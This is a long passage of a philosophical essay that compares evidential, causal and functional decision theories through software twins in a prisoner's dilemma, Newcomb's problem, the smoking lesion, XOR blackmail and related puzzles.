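| 100% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

For games like the one with the minutes, Lewis calculates that cooperating is better when the probability that the players match is above (1 + r)/2, where r is the smaller prize divided by the larger. If the chance of a match depends on what you do, he uses the average of the two chances. The average is enough in that game because confessing adds the same thousand minutes whatever the other player does. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so the two chances have different weights. If a is the chance that the other player cooperates given that you do, and b is the chance that the other player defects given that you do, cooperating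 is better when 3a + 4b > 5. This holds when a is 50% and b is 90%, but not when a is 90% and b is 50%, although the average is 70% both times.

Leslie also considers cutting the bonus for confessing alone from a thousand minutes to one. This lowers the probability with which the players need to match to just over 0.5000005, but it doesn't make them any more alike. He thinks it would be "science fiction" to declare that no such correlation could exist. He may be right, but nobody could measure a correlation that small between two actual prisoners.

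### The dominance argument and the actor

The dominance argument in Leslie's game is that confessing earns an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica does. Leslie thinks this argument wrongly treats the two choices as disconnected. He admits that they are causally disconnected. But nobody would reason this way if pushing a button caused the replica to push the same one, and he holds that quasi-causing can guarantee the result just as well.

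Leslie tests the argument by replacing the computer with an actor who tries to copy you and nearly always succeeds. Your choice now causes the actor's. The table still has the same four results, and confessing still looks better in both columns. But confessing would be foolish, because the actor would almost certainly confess too and you would get only a thousand minutes.

Causal decision theorists agree about the actor. Your act affects what he does, so the weights in their formula differ between the two acts. If he copies you 92% of the time, they value not confessing at 920,000 minutes and confessing at 81,000, as an evidential theorist does. Like the student's exam, the example shows only that a dominance argument requires some kind of independence, not that causal independence is insufficient. To reach that conclusion, Leslie needs his claim that quasi-control is as good as control,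 which Lewis rejects. Lewis thinks it is rational to defect however alike the partners are, because neither partner's act affects whether the other cooperates.

The causal reply, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that cooperating with a psychological twin is "auspicious but not efficacious". A causal theorist can accept that if you throw a stone, your double will throw one too. Such a conditional may be true only because the two events have a common source. For example, your newspaper and mine may print the same agency report. If yours gives the score as a draw, so does mine, but writing "we won" across your copy won't alter mine, because your copy has no effect on what mine says.

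Leslie has a good answer to the newspaper comparison. If he scribbles on his newspaper, his double scribbles on the matching one, so nothing he decides to do will break the match. Causal theorists calculate as if the act came from outside and left everything that led up to it unchanged, but neither Leslie nor a software twin can act from outside. The causal theorist will answer that this only explains why Leslie never sees a mismatch, and doesn't show that he brings about the match.

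One difference between the actor and the twin does favour the causal side. Suppose a friend has seen which button your twin pressed but can't tell you. You know the friend would advise you to take the thousand, because doing so makes you a thousand richer whichever button it was. A friend watching the actor couldn't give that advice, because the actor waits to see what you do. An evidential theorist can reply that she doesn't know what the friend knows. If she did, her choice would no longer be evidence about her twin's, and she would take the thousand too. But then she is in the uncomfortable position of rejecting advice that she knows she would follow if she learned what the friend saw, whichever button it was.

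The causal side also has an awkward result. The software twin that gave its partner a 1% chance of cooperating valued sending the million at $10,000, yet if it sent the million, it would certainly receive a million. Carlsmith objects that causal theorists are comparing expected utilities that nobody should actually expect. They can reply that the figures aren't forecasts and that only the $1,000 difference between them matters. That is the difference the act makes, and it is the same whatever probability the agent starts with. This reply is consistent, but it gives "expected utility" a meaning that has little to do with what the agent expects to get.

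Leslie relies on experience as well as argument. He asks you to imagine waving your arms wildly for hours while the replica on the screen copies every movement. He then asks whether you would press the button labelled with a mere thousand minutes because logic seemed to require it. Carlsmith makes a similar appeal, which he attributes to Gary Drescher. He asks you to imagine playing Newcomb's problem over and over with toy money before playing for real. After enough rounds, he suggests, you would feel that you could decide what was in the opaque box.

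These exercises mostly show that the correlation exists, which causal theorists never denied. In ordinary life, anything that copies our movements for hours is a mirror image or a mimic, and we do control those. So we would probably feel in control of a replica whether or not we had any reason to act on the feeling. Leslie's screen looks just like a mirror, which makes the feeling even harder to trust.

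### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Cooperating twins end up with a million each, and defecting twins with a thousand. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem have a similar advantage over those who take both, and sometimes taunt them by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, answers that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the predictor had already reserved the millions for irrational people. He writes that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, a term he uses to avoid suggesting that the irrational choice causes the reward.

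Lewis didn't expect this answer to change anyone's mind. He says one-boxers are persuaded by the conditional "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers are persuaded by "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". The two sides need not even agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich, whatever irrationality turns out to be, because Lewis found that a consistent one-boxer can deny it.

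In his proof, a predictor who is as reliable as ever announces that from now on he will leave a million only when he forecasts the choice that evidential decision theory condemns. Suppose the theory condemns taking one box. Then anyone who takes one box can be almost sure of the million, so the theory recommends it after all. If the theory condemns taking both boxes, the same reasoning leads it to recommend taking both. The two choices can't be tied either, because the predictor would then never leave a million, and taking both boxes would be better by the visible thousand. Every case leads to a contradiction, so no such predictor could exist. Nobody can openly offer riches for choices that are irrational by evidential standards, because the offer would make them rational by those standards. Lewis concluded that the argument ends in a standoff.

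*Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument doesn't resolve the debate over causal decision theory. Gallow (2021), in *Riches and Rationality*, tries to do more for the two-boxer than show that the argument is inconclusive. His paper is a debate between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe eventually endorses a new causal theory on which the sign of rationality is the wealth a person creates in the long run, not the wealth she has. One could apply this distinction to the software twins. A system that sends its twin a million and receives a million is rich, but its money came from its twin's choice, while its own choice cost it a thousand.

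Lewis's talk of rewarding irrationality fits the twins less well than it fits Newcomb's problem, because the million comes from a twin who doesn't care how rational its partner is. A causal theorist can say instead that cooperators are lucky in their partners, and that the taunt compares people with different partners. Among players whose partners send them the million, those who also take the thousand finish ahead, with $1,001,000. This is a fair point about ordinary prisoners, but with perfect twins nobody finishes with $1,001,000, because every system that takes the thousand has a twin that does the same.

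### Was the other option ever possible?

It may seem that the software twins never had a choice. Suppose both take the thousand. Their program and inputs guaranteed that they would. To say that if one twin had sent the million, the other would have sent one too is to suppose that a program which can only output "take" outputs "send". That is a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the other twin would still have taken the thousand. People who argue for cooperating dismiss the outcomes in which the twins differ as impossible, but if the twins were going to defect, the outcome in which both cooperate was impossible too.

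If this objection worked, it would work against every decision in a deterministic world. You could not sensibly wonder whether to make a sandwich, since one of the answers would already be impossible. A chess program examines many moves it won't play. Its code and the position determine its move, but the examination is still useful because it is how the program arrives at that move. Leslie even welcomes determinism. He thinks that if his decisions depended partly on quantum randomness, he would be to that extent a puppet of chance.

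The evidential calculation also requires only that the agent doesn't yet know which option it will choose, and so gives each some probability. The unchosen option doesn't have to be possible in any deep sense. Lewis relies on a similar condition in his proof about the predictor, insisting that someone still deliberating can't yet be sure what he will do. A software twin in that position knows that the two choices will match, but doesn't yet know whether both systems will send or both will take. It can reasonably treat mismatched choices, which it has already ruled out, differently from the two matching outcomes, which it hasn't.

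The objection is, if anything, a bigger problem for the dominance argument, which needs the outcomes in which the twins differ. A causal theorist can make sense of these outcomes by imagining that a circuit fails in one machine while the other carries on as before. But a circuit failure isn't much like a choice, and it is strange to decide against sending the million because of what would happen if one machine broke down. A related problem arises for someone who can bet on what the laws of nature determine.

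But neither side needs perfect determinism. Suppose the copying introduces small errors, so that the two systems' choices match only 99% of the time, and one system has a blue hat and the other a red one, so that each knows which it is. All four results are then possible. An evidential theorist still prefers sending by a wide margin, and a causal theorist still prefers taking by $1,000. Carlsmith thinks that the perfect case is more vivid but that his argument doesn't depend on it.

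The feeling of control is weaker when the two systems are not exact copies. Two slightly different systems would soon draw different pictures on their whiteboards, and a system that learned its twin had already chosen might reason differently from one that didn't know this. They could still choose the same button almost every time, as long as their differences had little effect on that choice.

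## Is correlation enough to give a reason?

Under evidential decision theory, the software twins should cooperate, but the theory has no special rule for twins. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed (2021) argues that people decide better when they consider what their decisions reveal instead of what those decisions cause. If he is right, the twins should cooperate simply because their choices are correlated. But then a correlation between your choice and a disease should also count as a reason for or against that choice.

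### The smoking lesion

Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem is the usual test. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also tends to give them a fatal cancer, so smokers get the cancer much more often than non-smokers. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't tell whether she has the lesion.

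Suppose half of a population of 10,000 have the lesion, and 90% of those with it smoke, compared with 10% of those without it.

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 4,500 | 4,455 | 500 | 495 |
| No lesion | 500 | 5 | 4,500 | 45 |
| Everyone | 5,000 | 4,460 (89.2%) | 5,000 | 540 (10.8%) |

In the population as a whole, smoking is strong evidence of cancer. Among people with the lesion, though, smokers and non-smokers get cancer at the same rate, and the same is true among people without it. The lesion therefore screens off smoking from cancer: once you know whether someone has the lesion, her smoking is no further evidence about her health. But the agent doesn't know this about herself, so her sums are:

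```
V(smoke)   = 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000  =  $109,000
V(refrain) = 0.892 × $1,000,000           =  $892,000

U(smoke)   = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + $1,000    =  $501,000
U(refrain) = 0.5 × $1,000,000             =  $500,000
```

Evidential decision theory seems to tell her not to smoke. This looks foolish, because she would give up something she enjoys without making herself any safer. Lewis called this kind of behaviour "managing the news".

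Some writers dislike the smoking example because smoking does cause cancer. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) instead uses a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half the population has it, and 80% of infected people would pet a kitten, compared with 20% of healthy people. Petting the kitten is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10. The evidential values are −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, while the causal values are −4 and −5. An evidential reasoner therefore doesn't pet the kitten, even though petting it can't infect her.

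These cases threaten the argument for cooperating with a twin because the calculations in both have the same form. Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't consistently take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking case. In both problems, something she can't affect determines whether she gets the large prize, and she chooses only whether to accept a small one.

### The tickle defence

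Evidential decision theorists have a good reply, known as the tickle defence. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed it, and Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument. Applied to the lesion, it goes like this:

1. The lesion doesn't move anyone's hand to a cigarette. It leads people to smoke by giving them an urge to smoke.
2. A self-aware agent notices whether she has the urge before she decides.
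3. Among people who have the urge, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who resist. Once she has noticed the urge, her choice is no further evidence about the lesion.
4. An evidential reasoner should use everything she knows. She should therefore compare smokers and non-smokers who feel as she does, and they get cancer equally often.

Suppose that everyone with the lesion has the urge and nobody else does, and that the agent would enjoy smoking either way. Her values are then:

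| What she notices | V(smoke) | V(refrain) |
|---|---|---|
| An urge | $11,000 | $10,000 |
| No urge | $991,000 | $990,000 |

The urge is strong evidence that she will get cancer, but refraining can't change that, so she may as well smoke. The urge doesn't have to be a perfect sign of the lesion. If only 90% of the people who felt it had the lesion, her risk of cancer would be 89.2% whether she smoked or not. The defence only requires that the lesion has no way of influencing her choice except through the urge.

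Eells thought that careful reasoners always have evidence like this urge. If a common cause influences a rational person's choice, he argued, it must do so through her beliefs and desires, and she can find out what those are. He called this knowledge a "metatickle". The argument would also apply to Newcomb's problem, which creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to cooperate with a twin. If the predictor's forecast depends only on the agent's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are, then taking one box is no further evidence of the million and she should take both. Eells and the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey welcomed this result. An evidential theorist who wants to smoke and also cooperate with a twin has to explain why self-knowledge removes the correlation between smoking and disease but not the one between the twins' choices.

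A plausible explanation is that a smoker can notice her urge while her decision is still open, but a software twin can learn what its program will do only by finishing the calculation. This is true even if it knows all its beliefs and aims and knows that its twin has the same ones. Until it finishes, its choice is still evidence about its twin's.

Jeffrey hoped that finishing the calculation would help, because people act on the beliefs they have at the end of deliberation. Skyrms found a problem with this. Suppose someone keeps moving towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential value. While she is undecided, taking one box is much better evidence of the million, so she moves towards that. As she grows surer of her choice, making it gives her less new evidence, and the difference it makes to her probability of finding the million shrinks. When that difference is a tenth of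 a percentage point, it is worth $1,000, the same amount she would gain by taking both boxes, so the two options have equal evidential value. She stops there, nearly certain to take one box. She ends up taking both only if she was already close to doing so when she started.

Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and constructs models in which deliberation does lead an evidential reasoner to take both boxes. But he thinks evidential and causal decision theory still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective, for example because she doubts that her deliberation will control what she does.

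### When the urge is hidden

If the agent can't observe her urge to smoke, the tickle defence is unavailable. She has to use the figures for the whole population, which imply that she should refrain. But it is hard to imagine someone weighing how much she would enjoy a cigarette while having no idea whether she wants one. Eells complained that the problem becomes contrived once spelled out like this.

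Yudkowsky and Soares reject evidential decision theory, but they agree and call the problem "badly confused". If everyone in the population reasoned evidentially, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion couldn't be correlated. For the correlation to exist, most people would have to decide differently, and the agent would have to be unaware that she differed from them. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

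This is a strong objection to the smoking lesion, but some correlations do hold among evidential reasoners. In another problem from the same paper, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she is almost certain that she will take the $1. If she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has probably struck her, and she can expect to lose $900 overall. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief, but that belief is a terrible reason to turn down an extra $99.

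An evidential theorist can say that nobody should start out with such a belief. That seems right, but it is hard to explain why without saying that she could take the $100 and nothing bad would come of it.

### Christiano's account of causal structure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that evidential reasoners can tell helpful correlations from misleading ones without a separate idea of cause. A causal graph implies that certain correlations will disappear once certain facts are known. In the lesion graph, for example, smoking and cancer are correlated in the population but not among people who all have the lesion. Christiano holds that, for making decisions, causal structure is nothing more than patterns like this. One could still ask why the world contains these patterns, but the answer wouldn't affect what anyone should do.

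His argument for this is short. Suppose an agent is choosing X in order to improve Y, and her beliefs fit all the patterns that some causal graph implies. The graph has to include the agent herself and the reasoning that leads to her choice. Let Z stand for all the inputs to that reasoning, including what she has observed. Anything earlier that influences X has to do so through Z. Once she holds Z fixed, the only remaining correlation between X and Y comes from the effects of X:

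```
P(Y | X and Z)  =  P(Y | do(X) and Z)
```

An evidential reasoner who takes Z into account will therefore make the same choice as a causal reasoner who uses the same graph. The tickle defence is a special case in which the urge is part of Z.

Christiano thinks the two theories can still disagree about twins and predictors, because real reasoners don't know everything that follows from what they know. If you haven't worked out a long multiplication, you will expect two calculators to give the same answer, and learning how each one was built won't change that. Similarly, an agent who is still deliberating expects an identical agent to reach the same decision. This correlation doesn't come from any physical cause that she could hold fixed. An evidential reasoner will be inclined to treat it like a causal connection, while a causal reasoner will ignore it.

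One of Christiano's readers objected that the graphs A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same correlations, so correlations can't show which way causation runs. Christiano replied that the graphs differ once the agent's decision is added. A decision that influences A will be correlated with C in the first graph but not in the second. This is a good answer for anything the agent can influence, but it is less clear how it helps with parts of the world that she can only observe.

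Another reader thought that Christiano's argument tacitly relied on causation, since the agent needs to know what the inputs to her decision are. Others answered that every decision theory has to give the agent some inputs, and that she can know what she has observed without having a causal theory of it. A more serious difficulty is that she may not have access to all the inputs. She can't hold fixed an urge she doesn't know about, so the argument fails in the same cases as the tickle defence.

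A reader also objected that Christiano misuses the theories' names, because evidential decision theory by definition makes no use of causation and causal decision theory leaves the deciding agent out of the graph. If so, Christiano has shown only that two new theories agree. But the objection doesn't affect his main claim that conditional probabilities are enough to reach sensible decisions in ordinary cases. If he is right about that, the slogan that correlation isn't causation isn't a problem for evidential decision theory.

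### Leaving a computer alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that conditional probabilities aren't enough even in some ordinary cases. In one example, your computer usually works well but sometimes freezes. You know nothing about repairing computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should obviously leave it alone, and two claims seem to explain why. Leaving it alone won't change the probability that it works, and interfering will lower that probability. Vassend argues that an evidential reasoner can't accept both claims.

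His formal example is a system that works only when its two parts are in matching positions. One part is hidden and equally likely to be up or down. It moves the other part, a visible switch, to match 90% of the time, so the system works 90% of the time if you leave the switch alone. If you force the switch into either position, you break the connection between the parts, and the system works only half the time.

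Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that you will force the switch up, a 10% chance that you will force it down and an 80% chance that you will go to the cinema instead. Your overall probability that the system will work is then:

```
0.8 × 0.9  +  0.1 × 0.5  +  0.1 × 0.5  =  0.82
```

Going to the cinema raises this probability from 82% to 90%, so the first claim is false. The same thing happens with other numbers, because your overall probability is a weighted average of the probabilities given each act. If interfering is worse than average, leaving the system alone must be better than average, unless you are certain that you won't interfere.

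In the smoking lesion, an evidential reasoner could hold the common cause fixed. That doesn't help here, because nothing influences both her choice and the system. A causal reasoner can start with her probabilities for the undisturbed system and ask how each intervention would change them. Leaving the system alone is not an intervention, so it doesn't change her probabilities.

Several reviewers objected that evidential decision theory still gives the right advice, since 90% is better than 50%. Vassend replies that people often lack exact probabilities and decide by reasoning from the two claims, and that a theory of rational choice should be able to represent this reasoning. He adds that the evidential view makes it harder to learn from experience. If your computer has frozen about once every three weeks, you would naturally put the chance that it will run next week without freezing at two-thirds.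 An evidential reasoner can't simply adopt this figure, because her probability also has to reflect the chance that she will try to fix the computer.

This seems a small drawback. You left the computer alone during the weeks you are counting, so the two-thirds is already the probability that it will work given that you leave it alone. An evidential reasoner needs only to judge that the probability is lower given an amateur repair, and she doesn't need an exact figure for that. She gets the right answer for a reason that is easy to understand, even if she can't describe it in quite the way Vassend would like.

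Vassend makes another point that is harder to answer. An evidential theorist could set P(S | A) equal to P(S | do(A)) in every case, which would make her theory the same as causal decision theory. To hold a distinct view, she has to say which conditional probabilities an agent's evidence supports. Christiano's account is one attempt to do this.

### XOR blackmail

Benya Fallenstein, an AI safety researcher, was also dissatisfied with the smoking lesion, because an AI system would know its own utility function and so would know whether it wanted to smoke. Fallenstein and Nate Soares devised a problem in which self-knowledge doesn't help. In the original version, an AI system trades shares and faces a possible scandal at a company it has invested in. Yudkowsky and Soares's version uses a house instead.

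You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer who can predict your behaviour perfectly finds out whether the rumour is true. She sends you a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: you have termites, or you will pay if you get the letter. (This condition is an "exclusive or", or XOR.) The letter explains all this, and you believe it. Before any letter arrives, the chance of termites is 1%.

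Once you have the letter, paying means you don't have termites and refusing means you do. An evidential reasoner values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so she pays. A causal reasoner refuses, however likely she thinks termites are, because paying has no effect on whether she has them and refusing saves her $1,000.

The results over all the households that the blackmailer might investigate favour refusing:

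| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would pay | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| People who would refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

People who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse. The only difference is that those who would pay lose $1,000 whenever their house is sound, or $990 on average.

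The tickle defence doesn't work here, because an evidential reasoner may know all her own beliefs and desires, and even know that she is about to pay, and still think that refusing would mean she had termites. One reader of Fallenstein's post pointed out that she wouldn't be happy about this. If she knew about the scheme in advance, she would have the blackmailer's messages sent straight to her spam folder. She would pay up to $990 to avoid ever seeing one, but would still pay the blackmailer if one reached her.

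She can say in her defence that, among people who have received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 each and those who refuse lose $1,000,000 each. One-boxers make the same kind of comparison when they ask why two-boxers aren't rich. A causal theorist will answer that the payers were lucky to have sound houses, and here the answer is convincing. The blackmailer created the correlation by sending letters only to owners of sound houses who would pay and owners of infested houses who wouldn't.

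### Betting on the past

Ahmed defends evidential decision theory in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), partly by accepting that its advice is sometimes odd and partly by arguing that causal decision theory is worse. He considers medical, economic and other supposedly realistic examples in which evidential decision theory is said to give bad advice, and rejects most of them. He also describes cases in which causal decision theory seems to go wrong because the agent believes that the laws of nature are deterministic.

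A choice between two bets shows the problem. Let P be the proposition that the distant past and the laws of nature together determine that you will take the second bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first bet | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take the second bet | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The first bet is $9 better whether P is true or false, and you can't affect the distant past or the laws, so the dominance argument favours it. But if you are sure the laws are deterministic, you know that taking the first bet would mean P was false and you would lose $1, while taking the second would mean P was true and you would win $1. An evidential reasoner takes the second bet, and it is very hard to think she is making a mistake.

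Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends causal decision theory against Ahmed and a related proof by Adam Elga, partly by treating the laws of nature as a kind of predictor. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks Newcomb's problem supports causal decision theory but Ahmed's examples support its rival, and so proposes a new theory. In a review of Ahmed's book, Weirich (2015) describes the basic question as whether a rational choice aims at good effects or good news. The bet is awkward for anyone who answers "good effects", because the option with the better effects is certain to lose money.

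### Which correlations matter?

Correlation gives a bad reason in XOR blackmail but seems to give a good one in the bet. The strength of the correlation can't explain the difference, because it is perfect in both cases. Causation can't explain it either, since your choice doesn't cause the termites or the distant past.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a test that separates the smoking lesion from Newcomb's problem, which is whether a causal reasoner would bind herself to the choice in advance. She would bind herself to take one box, but not to avoid smoking, because that wouldn't lower her risk of cancer. But she also has no causal reason to bind herself for the sake of a twin who separated from her long ago, so by this test the twin case would belong with the smoking lesion.

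A more useful question is whether the other fact could have stayed the same if the agent had chosen differently. A smoker with the lesion could have refrained and still had the lesion. Someone who pays the blackmailer could have been a person who refuses, and her house would have been just as sound, though she wouldn't have received a letter. But if determinism is true, an agent couldn't have taken the other bet unless the past or the laws had been different. And a software twin couldn't have sent the million unless the program it shares with its twin had produced a different output, in which case the other twin would have sent the million too.

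A causal theorist can rightly object that this way of asking the question allows the backtracking her theory was designed to exclude, but the bet gives her some reason to reconsider whether all backtracking is a mistake. An evidential theorist who wants to cooperate with her twin and refuse to pay the blackmailer can't appeal to correlation alone, because P(S | A) doesn't distinguish between the two cases. She could keep her theory and pay the blackmailer, at an average cost of $990. Otherwise, her reason for cooperating has to depend on what makes the twins' choices match.

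## Is logical dependence a connection of its own?

The software twins' choices match because both machines run the same program on the same inputs. Functional decision theorists think this gives the twins a reason to cooperate that correlation alone would not. On their theory, each twin should choose as if it were deciding what the program does in both machines.

### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to explain logical dependence. Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are adding 6288 and 1048. If you see one display 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other will too, although no signal passes between them and they may differ in design. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the function the calculators are computing.

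They treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. A coincidence doesn't involve dependence of either sort. The Paris calculator and one in Tokyo might both happen to be pink, but the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

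Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators can agree without a common cause. All calculators on Earth share some history, but we might find a working one on the other side of the universe, built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves. Its answers would match ours without any shared history. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that arithmetic connects the two machines. Perhaps the answers match only because each machine, separately, is good at adding. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what sort of thing a function is, and say they speak of one mainly to simplify the exposition.

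### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky developed the idea in a 2010 paper on timeless decision theory. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* describes the theory as using a causal graph in which some nodes stand for logical facts, including the output of the agent's decision procedure. The agent applies the do() operation to the node for that output instead of to her physical act.

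Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, posted on LessWrong in 2009, combines a similar idea with the choice of a policy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines a policy as a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. An updateless agent works out which policy is best before taking account of what she has observed, and then takes the action it assigns to her actual observation.

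Functional decision theory is the more general theory that Yudkowsky and Soares presented in 2017. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, later defended it in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Its rule looks very much like the causal one:

```
Causal:      choose the a that maximises
             E( utility | do(my act = a), what I have observed )

Functional:  choose the a that maximises
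             E( utility | do(my procedure's output on what I have observed = a) )
```

E stands for expected value. A causal reasoner uses her observations to update her beliefs about the world. In the functional rule, an observation only determines which node the agent sets, since her procedure may give different outputs for different observations. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy, but they expect the difference to matter only in some problems with several agents.

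### The twins and the boxes, step by step

A software twin that follows the functional rule would reason like this:

1. It draws a graph with a node for what its program outputs on these inputs. Arrows lead from that node to its own choice and to its twin's choice, and from both choices to the money it receives.
2. It sets the node to "send". Both systems send the million, so it receives $1,000,000.
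3. It sets the node to "take". Both systems take the thousand, so it receives $1,000.
4. The first result is better, so the program outputs "send".

A causal reasoner would set its own choice instead. No arrow leads from there to the twin's choice, so it would take the thousand.

In Newcomb's problem, the procedure's output has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the forecast, because the predictor has modelled how she decides. If the predictor is 99% accurate, setting the output to "one box" makes it 99% likely that the million is there, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely. Taking one box is therefore worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. An evidential reasoner gets the same values, but this agent didn't treat her act as evidence. One might object that once she knows she is going to take one box, she should be 99% sure that the million is there and take the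 other box as well. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she could take both only if her procedure had a different output, and the forecast would then probably have been different too. When she imagines acting differently, she also imagines her procedure's output being different, without believing that her choice causally affects the past.

The functional and evidential rules give different advice when the agent's act is correlated with something that her procedure's output doesn't affect. In the smoking lesion problem, the output affects whether she smokes but not whether she has the lesion, so under the functional rule she smokes. In XOR blackmail, it affects whether she gets the letter but not whether she has termites, so she refuses to pay.

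A causal reasoner also refuses to pay, but he has an odd view of what would have happened if he had paid. If he has termites, he thinks he would still have received the letter and would have lost the $1,000 as well. But the blackmailer never sends letters to people with termites who would pay. A functional reasoner in the same position thinks that no letter would have come if she had been going to pay.

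In Parfit's hitchhiker, the functional reasoner pays, while the causal and evidential reasoners do not. She sets the node for her procedure's output on the input "I am in the city", which affects both the driver's forecast and the payment. So she compares the prospects she had in the desert, even though she can see that she is already safe.

### Where each theory intervenes

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that functional decision theory makes two separate changes to causal decision theory. A mechanised graph gives each ordinary variable an extra node for the mechanism that determines how it responds to its inputs. For a decision, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule. Leaving out the mechanism for money, Newcomb's problem looks like this:

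```
decision rule  →  decision  →  money
decision rule  →  predictor's mechanism  →  forecast  →  money
```

An evidential reasoner conditions on her decision, which is evidence about her rule and therefore about the forecast. A causal reasoner intervenes on his decision, which removes the arrow from the rule to the decision, so the decision is not evidence about the forecast. A functional reasoner intervenes on the rule itself, which changes both the decision and the forecast.

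Every arrow in this graph can be an ordinary causal one, because the predictor examined the agent's rule before making the forecast. An agent could therefore set her rule and take one box without appealing to logical dependence. MacDermott and colleagues call this view updateless causal decision theory.

The twins are different because a change in one twin's rule can be understood in two ways. It might be a change in what the shared code compiles to on that twin's machine alone. The other twin's rule then stays the same, and the shared code is only a common cause. Or it might be a change in what the code compiles to on every machine, which changes the other twin's rule too. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph that represents the second kind of change "logical-causal", and functional decision theory needs such a graph to recommend cooperation.

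They distinguish six theories by how an agent treats her options and whether she takes her observations as given. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has filled the second box because it predicted that the agent would take only that box if she saw it full.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both | Cooperate |
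| Causal | Both | Both | Defect |
| Functional, taking observations as given | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional (updateless) | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The transparent problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's, so the table shows that an agent only has to choose her rule without taking her observations as given in order to pay the driver, and logical dependence isn't required. Of these three problems, only the twins problem gets different answers from the functional theory and the updateless causal theory.

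The updateless evidential theory is a more serious competitor, because it agrees with functional decision theory in every column and uses only correlations. It also gives the right answer in XOR blackmail, where a rule of refusing costs less on average than a rule of paying. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. The two theories seem to disagree only about cases such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers think are badly defined. If MacDermott and colleagues are right, an evidential theorist can cooperate with her twin and refuse the blackmailer without relying on a special logical connection, as long as she chooses her rule in advance.

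### A cousin of causal decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares call their theory a "cousin" of causal decision theory. They cite a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce that covers any theory on which agents should maximise expected utility, regardless of how they should imagine the results of their options. On this view, the two theories share an account of what makes an outcome good and differ only in which other facts an agent should treat as changed when imagining a different action.

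The difference is clearest if we suppose that a software twin whose program outputs "take" had sent the million instead. To suppose this, we have to reject something that is actually true, and what we reject differs with each theory.

| Theory | How the twin comes to send the million | The other twin |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | This machine departs from its program | Still takes the thousand |
| Functional | The program has an output that it can't in fact have | Sends the million |
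| Evidential | The program was one that outputs "send" all along | Sends the million |

This lets functional decision theorists explain why one's choice should ensure a double's choice but not the earlier conditions that led to both, a question Leslie left open. Imagining a different output for the same program and inputs doesn't require a different past, but it does require a breach of logic, which may seem a serious drawback.

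Armstrong (2020), in *ACDT*, gets similar results without mentioning logic. His agent begins as a causal reasoner, cutting the arrows into its decision, but then considers adding arrows from the decision to every other node in the graph. It learns from experience which graph predicts best, then uses that graph to choose as a causal reasoner would. After playing Newcomb's problem several times and trying both options, it will draw an arrow from its choice to the forecast and take one box. If it plays against a copy of itself, it will notice that they always make the same choice, and cooperate.

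The agent takes longer to learn XOR blackmail, because at first it has to take seriously an arrow from paying to the termites. It needs a good deal of experience to learn that only the arrow from paying to the letter improves its predictions. Armstrong takes no position on what the extra arrows represent. He points out that we also learned about ordinary causes from experience, and that people who met reliable predictors every day would have a different idea of causation.

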